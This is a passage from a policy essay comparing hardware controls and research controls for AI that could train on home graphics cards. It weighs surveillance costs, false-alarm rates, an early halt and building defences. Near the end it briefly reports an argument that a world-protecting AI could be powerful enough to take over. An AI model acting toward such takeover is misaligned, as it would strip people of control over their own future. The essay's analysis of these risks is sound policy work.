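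These figures are for one round of checks. If officials checked 100 million home machines every month, and each month's errors were independent, they would get 1.2 million false alarms a year.

Real cases would be far rarer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction even if punishment were certain. If the rate were exactly one in a million, 100 million machines would have 100 such owners. A detector that caught all of them would still flag 1,000 innocent people for each guilty one. Most of the 100 would probably never try to train an AI, which would make the ratio worse.

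The false alarms would also have different consequences. At a data centre, an official would question the operator, but at a home the official would have to search someone's files. An interview might damage a researcher's career, and the surveys of scientists of Chinese descent suggest that it would frighten many colleagues too. Seventy false alarms among researchers could therefore do more harm than one might expect from so few cases, though probably less than 100,000 home searches.

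Chip control would also lose much of its advantage in what it forbids. If one graphics card is enough, the government has to either take a common possession away from people or forbid them to run certain programs on it. Banning people from running programs they wrote at home is much like banning research.

### Before anyone knows the algorithm

Controls on research can focus on a fairly small group only while the key algorithm is unknown. To illustrate how hard even that would be, Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

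In the story, the US government might ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It would have to close university physics departments and force out many staff and students without publicly explaining why. Physicists with nothing to do would speculate about the secret, and some would work it out. One might show off by telling a friend, or publish the secret in protest. Scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway, so even restricting an entire discipline might only delay the disaster.

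Steven Byrnes thinks a similar ban in AI is hardly worth discussing. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that progress towards brain-like AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models (very small test systems) and post their papers and code online. He says regulating that activity would be "a hell of an ask". He cites American export restrictions on an algorithm, which failed to stop it from spreading and which the courts struck down as unconstitutional.

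Officials would also have trouble recognising the dangerous work. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes these researchers are sincere and expects them to convince regulators. He also thinks their methods could look irrelevant until two years, or much less, before superintelligence. If so, an inspector would have to identify the important project while it was still an obscure academic one.

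Byrnes expects that once AI developers understand roughly how the brain learns, they will fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. A government that took this seriously would have to add brain researchers to the computer scientists it watches, although the two groups together would still be much smaller than the population of card owners.

Byrnes gives good reasons to doubt that a ban could stop this research, but those reasons are less convincing against a policy that only tries to slow it. A government could cut grants or discourage companies from hiring people for the work without reading everyone's code. If he is right that even this would achieve little, the advantage does not reverse, because controlling research would have failed too.

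Nobody can write software to detect an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, so at this stage officials could only prepare to monitor home computers, for example by registering graphics cards or requiring new ones to report on their use. These measures would take some privacy from millions of people before there was anything to find.

A government could avoid observing buyers by regulating factories. If it limited the production or design of graphics cards years in advance, it would have to observe only a few manufacturers, and buyers would face higher prices or less capable cards. This is the best argument that governing chips would not become the more intrusive approach, since controlling research would put thousands of individuals under observation.

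But factory limits leave existing cards in people's homes, and changing the design of new ones may not work. Engineers could make cards worse at the large matrix multiplications that today's AI relies on, and someone could then discover an algorithm that works differently.

Governments may get some warning before home computers become dangerous. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If the commenter is right, controls on data centres would cover that first system, and governments would have more than a year to decide what to do next.

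Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which he calls "all-but-impossible to track or govern". That seems too strong for rented chips. Ten chips running for two months use about 14,600 chip-hours, so a cloud provider could report such a rental if the threshold were lowered from 27.8 million chip-hours by a factor of about 1,900. The lower threshold would cover the hospital group from the earlier example, but not the graduate student. At that level, chip control would intrude on many ordinary organisations but still leave most individuals alone.

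### After the algorithm is public

For a short time, only one company or laboratory might know how to train the new kind of AI. Controlling research would be least intrusive then, because the government could deal with a single organisation. Byrnes thinks such a group could deliberately slow down only if it kept the algorithm extremely secret and was far ahead of everyone else. Even then, he expects the delay to last months, not years.

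Once someone publishes the algorithm, the number of people who could have discovered it no longer matters. Anyone can read it and keep the code on a memory stick. To enforce a ban, the government would have to control what the whole population reads, stores and sends. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, partly because other people can rediscover whatever the government hides.

Control of ordinary materials could be just as oppressive. In Bostrom's story, after a few cities are destroyed, the authorities ban glass and seize batteries. They pay informants, raid homes and monitor people's digital activity, and might execute offenders on the spot. Graphics cards would be somewhat easier to control than glass because nobody can make one at home. If factories stopped making them, the supply would shrink as old cards wore out. But that would take years, and Byrnes expects training to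 take only a couple of weeks on a modest number of AI chips.

Chip control could even regain an advantage at this point, because people can store an algorithm on almost any device but need capable hardware to train an AI with it. Suppose a billion people own a device that could hold the code and 100 million own a machine that could run it. If both searches had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, searching for the code would wrongly flag a million people, while searching the capable machines would wrongly flag 100,000.

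Monitoring software would have to examine a home computer's programs and files to tell whether the computer was training the forbidden AI, and it would do the same to find a copy of the algorithm. It would therefore make little difference to the owner whether the law governed chips or knowledge.

Chip control is therefore most likely to become more intrusive than research control before anyone discovers how to make ordinary hardware sufficient, if a government can slow the relevant research but tries to control home computers by monitoring their owners. After the discovery is published, research control would probably affect more people than chip control, and both could be severe.

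### What governments could do

Governments could try to keep ordinary hardware from becoming dangerous, watch everyone, or build defences while large data centres are still ahead. They could also do nothing. The five questions about intrusion give roughly these answers:

| Response | Whom officials observe | What they learn | What the rules forbid | Innocent people investigated | Officials' discretion |
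|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early halt | Chip companies and AI researchers | Chip sales and research topics | Better chips and some research | Dozens, at a 0.1% error rate | Large, in defining dangerous research |
| General surveillance | Everyone | Almost everything people do | Little that is new | Millions | Very large |
| Building defences | Large data centres and some specialists | Little about private lives | Very little | Few | Depends on who runs the defences |
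| Doing nothing | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | None, unless a disaster follows | None, unless a disaster follows |

### Halting progress early

An early halt would be an attempt to avoid ever having to choose between controlling chips and controlling research at home. Scher and colleagues warn that the opportunity may pass, because hardware will spread and the chip supply chain may become less concentrated. Some changes in AI development could also make it impossible to verify countries' compliance. Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their agreement, but its final limits are strict. The ban on training above 10^24 operations would rule out new runs as large as those behind DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, both already downloadable in 2025.

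The effect of a halt depends on what stops. With methods improving threefold a year and cards 1.43-fold, a single graphics card would close its 200,000-fold gap with a large 2025 training run in about 8.4 years. Freezing card performance would extend the wait to 11 years. If governments froze methods instead and let cards improve, it would take 34 years:

ln(200,000) ÷ ln(1.43) ≈ 34

So stopping progress in algorithms would gain much more time than stopping progress in chips. An early halt would therefore mainly restrict research, with the prohibitions that involves, but nobody would have to monitor home computers while it lasted.

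If Byrnes is right about toy models, a cheap discovery could come from a university office even after large investments were cut off. Officials might then still have to police individual researchers, which supporters can hope to avoid. Byrnes adds that campaigns against language models may help people looking for a replacement, who can say they dislike language models too. A halt aimed only at giant training runs could have the same effect and make cheap alternatives more attractive.

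Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe for humanity's future. He prefers to slow especially dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because the small benefit of cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. A similar policy for AI would target research that makes training possible on very little hardware. It would affect far fewer researchers than a general halt, provided officials could recognise such research in advance.

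### Watching everyone

Bostrom discusses mass surveillance because he thinks the other measures could fail. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

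If individuals could cause such destruction with widely available materials, he argues, governments would need to stop them before they acted. His extreme example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software analyses the recordings in real time. When the software flags something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. The tags would also capture what people type and what is on their screens, so encryption would not hide a training run.

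Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each day, officers would have to look into the lives of 8 million innocent people. At ten minutes each, this would be full-time work for about 170,000 officers. The world could easily afford that, so cost alone may not protect people from such a system.

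The panopticon would intrude far more than a register of graphics cards or researchers, because it would record people's conversations and private lives as well as their work. It would not have to forbid anything new, so we learn little by asking whether a rule does so when its main burden is surveillance. It would also give enormous power to whoever ran it.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and leave unpopular minorities with nowhere to hide. He says little about these dangers because he aims to describe one reason for surveillance, not to weigh all the reasons for and against it. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, complained that it treated his idea as a plan that would solve everything. The essay's author conceded that some of the wording was sloppy.

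*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions two of Bostrom's assumptions, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first objection is weak if one person is enough to cause the disaster. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause one might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take. The second objection is stronger for AI, since halting development early could keep dangerous training beyond the reach of ordinary hardware, at least for a while.

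Timing is the most difficult part of Bostrom's argument, because a surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave governments only days or hours to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. Citizens would keep more privacy, but a future government could turn the system on for its own purposes. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce this danger, although Bostrom admits it is unclear how well such safeguards would work.

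### Building defences first

Sastry and colleagues suggest that society use the temporary advantage of large, governable data centres to develop defences before dangerous abilities spread to hardware the rules don't cover.

For example, a company with a large data centre might train a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and use it to repair hospital and power-station systems before criminals could train a similar one at home. There may be plenty of time for such repairs if a single card takes 11 years to match a leading data-centre run, but if it takes three, organisations that update their software slowly could still be vulnerable.

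Some defences would intrude on hardly anyone. Bostrom recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better air filters, which protect everyone in a building without identifying them. He would also have a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine for it, and would expand background checks in some laboratories. Those rules would affect biologists and their suppliers, but a government could control the materials someone would still need to make a weapon and leave graphics-card owners alone.

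This response is the most attractive for individual freedom, but it depends on defence keeping up with attack. Sastry and colleagues treat that balance as a question for further research. Byrnes is much more pessimistic because he expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly, and defences that companies had built with weaker AI might be useless against it. He also argues that an AI able to protect the whole world from other AIs would be powerful enough to take over. People might keep their privacy but still depend completely on whoever controlled that AI, or on the AI itself.

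### Doing nothing

Leaving home computers and researchers alone would not intrude on anyone at first. If training dangerous AI still required a data centre, or good defences arrived in time, this would turn out to be the best choice for privacy and freedom, because every other response would have restricted someone unnecessarily.

After a disaster, governments would probably impose tougher measures than they would have chosen calmly. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With one plotter per million people, a detector that caught every plotter could wrongly flag at most 0.01% of the population to stay within that ratio. If it wrongly flagged 0.1%, the authorities would lock up a thousand innocent people for each plotter.

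Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it could replace a worse one begun in a panic. The same reasoning supports milder preparations more strongly, such as air filters and software repairs, which would help in an emergency and give a future government very little power over its citizens.
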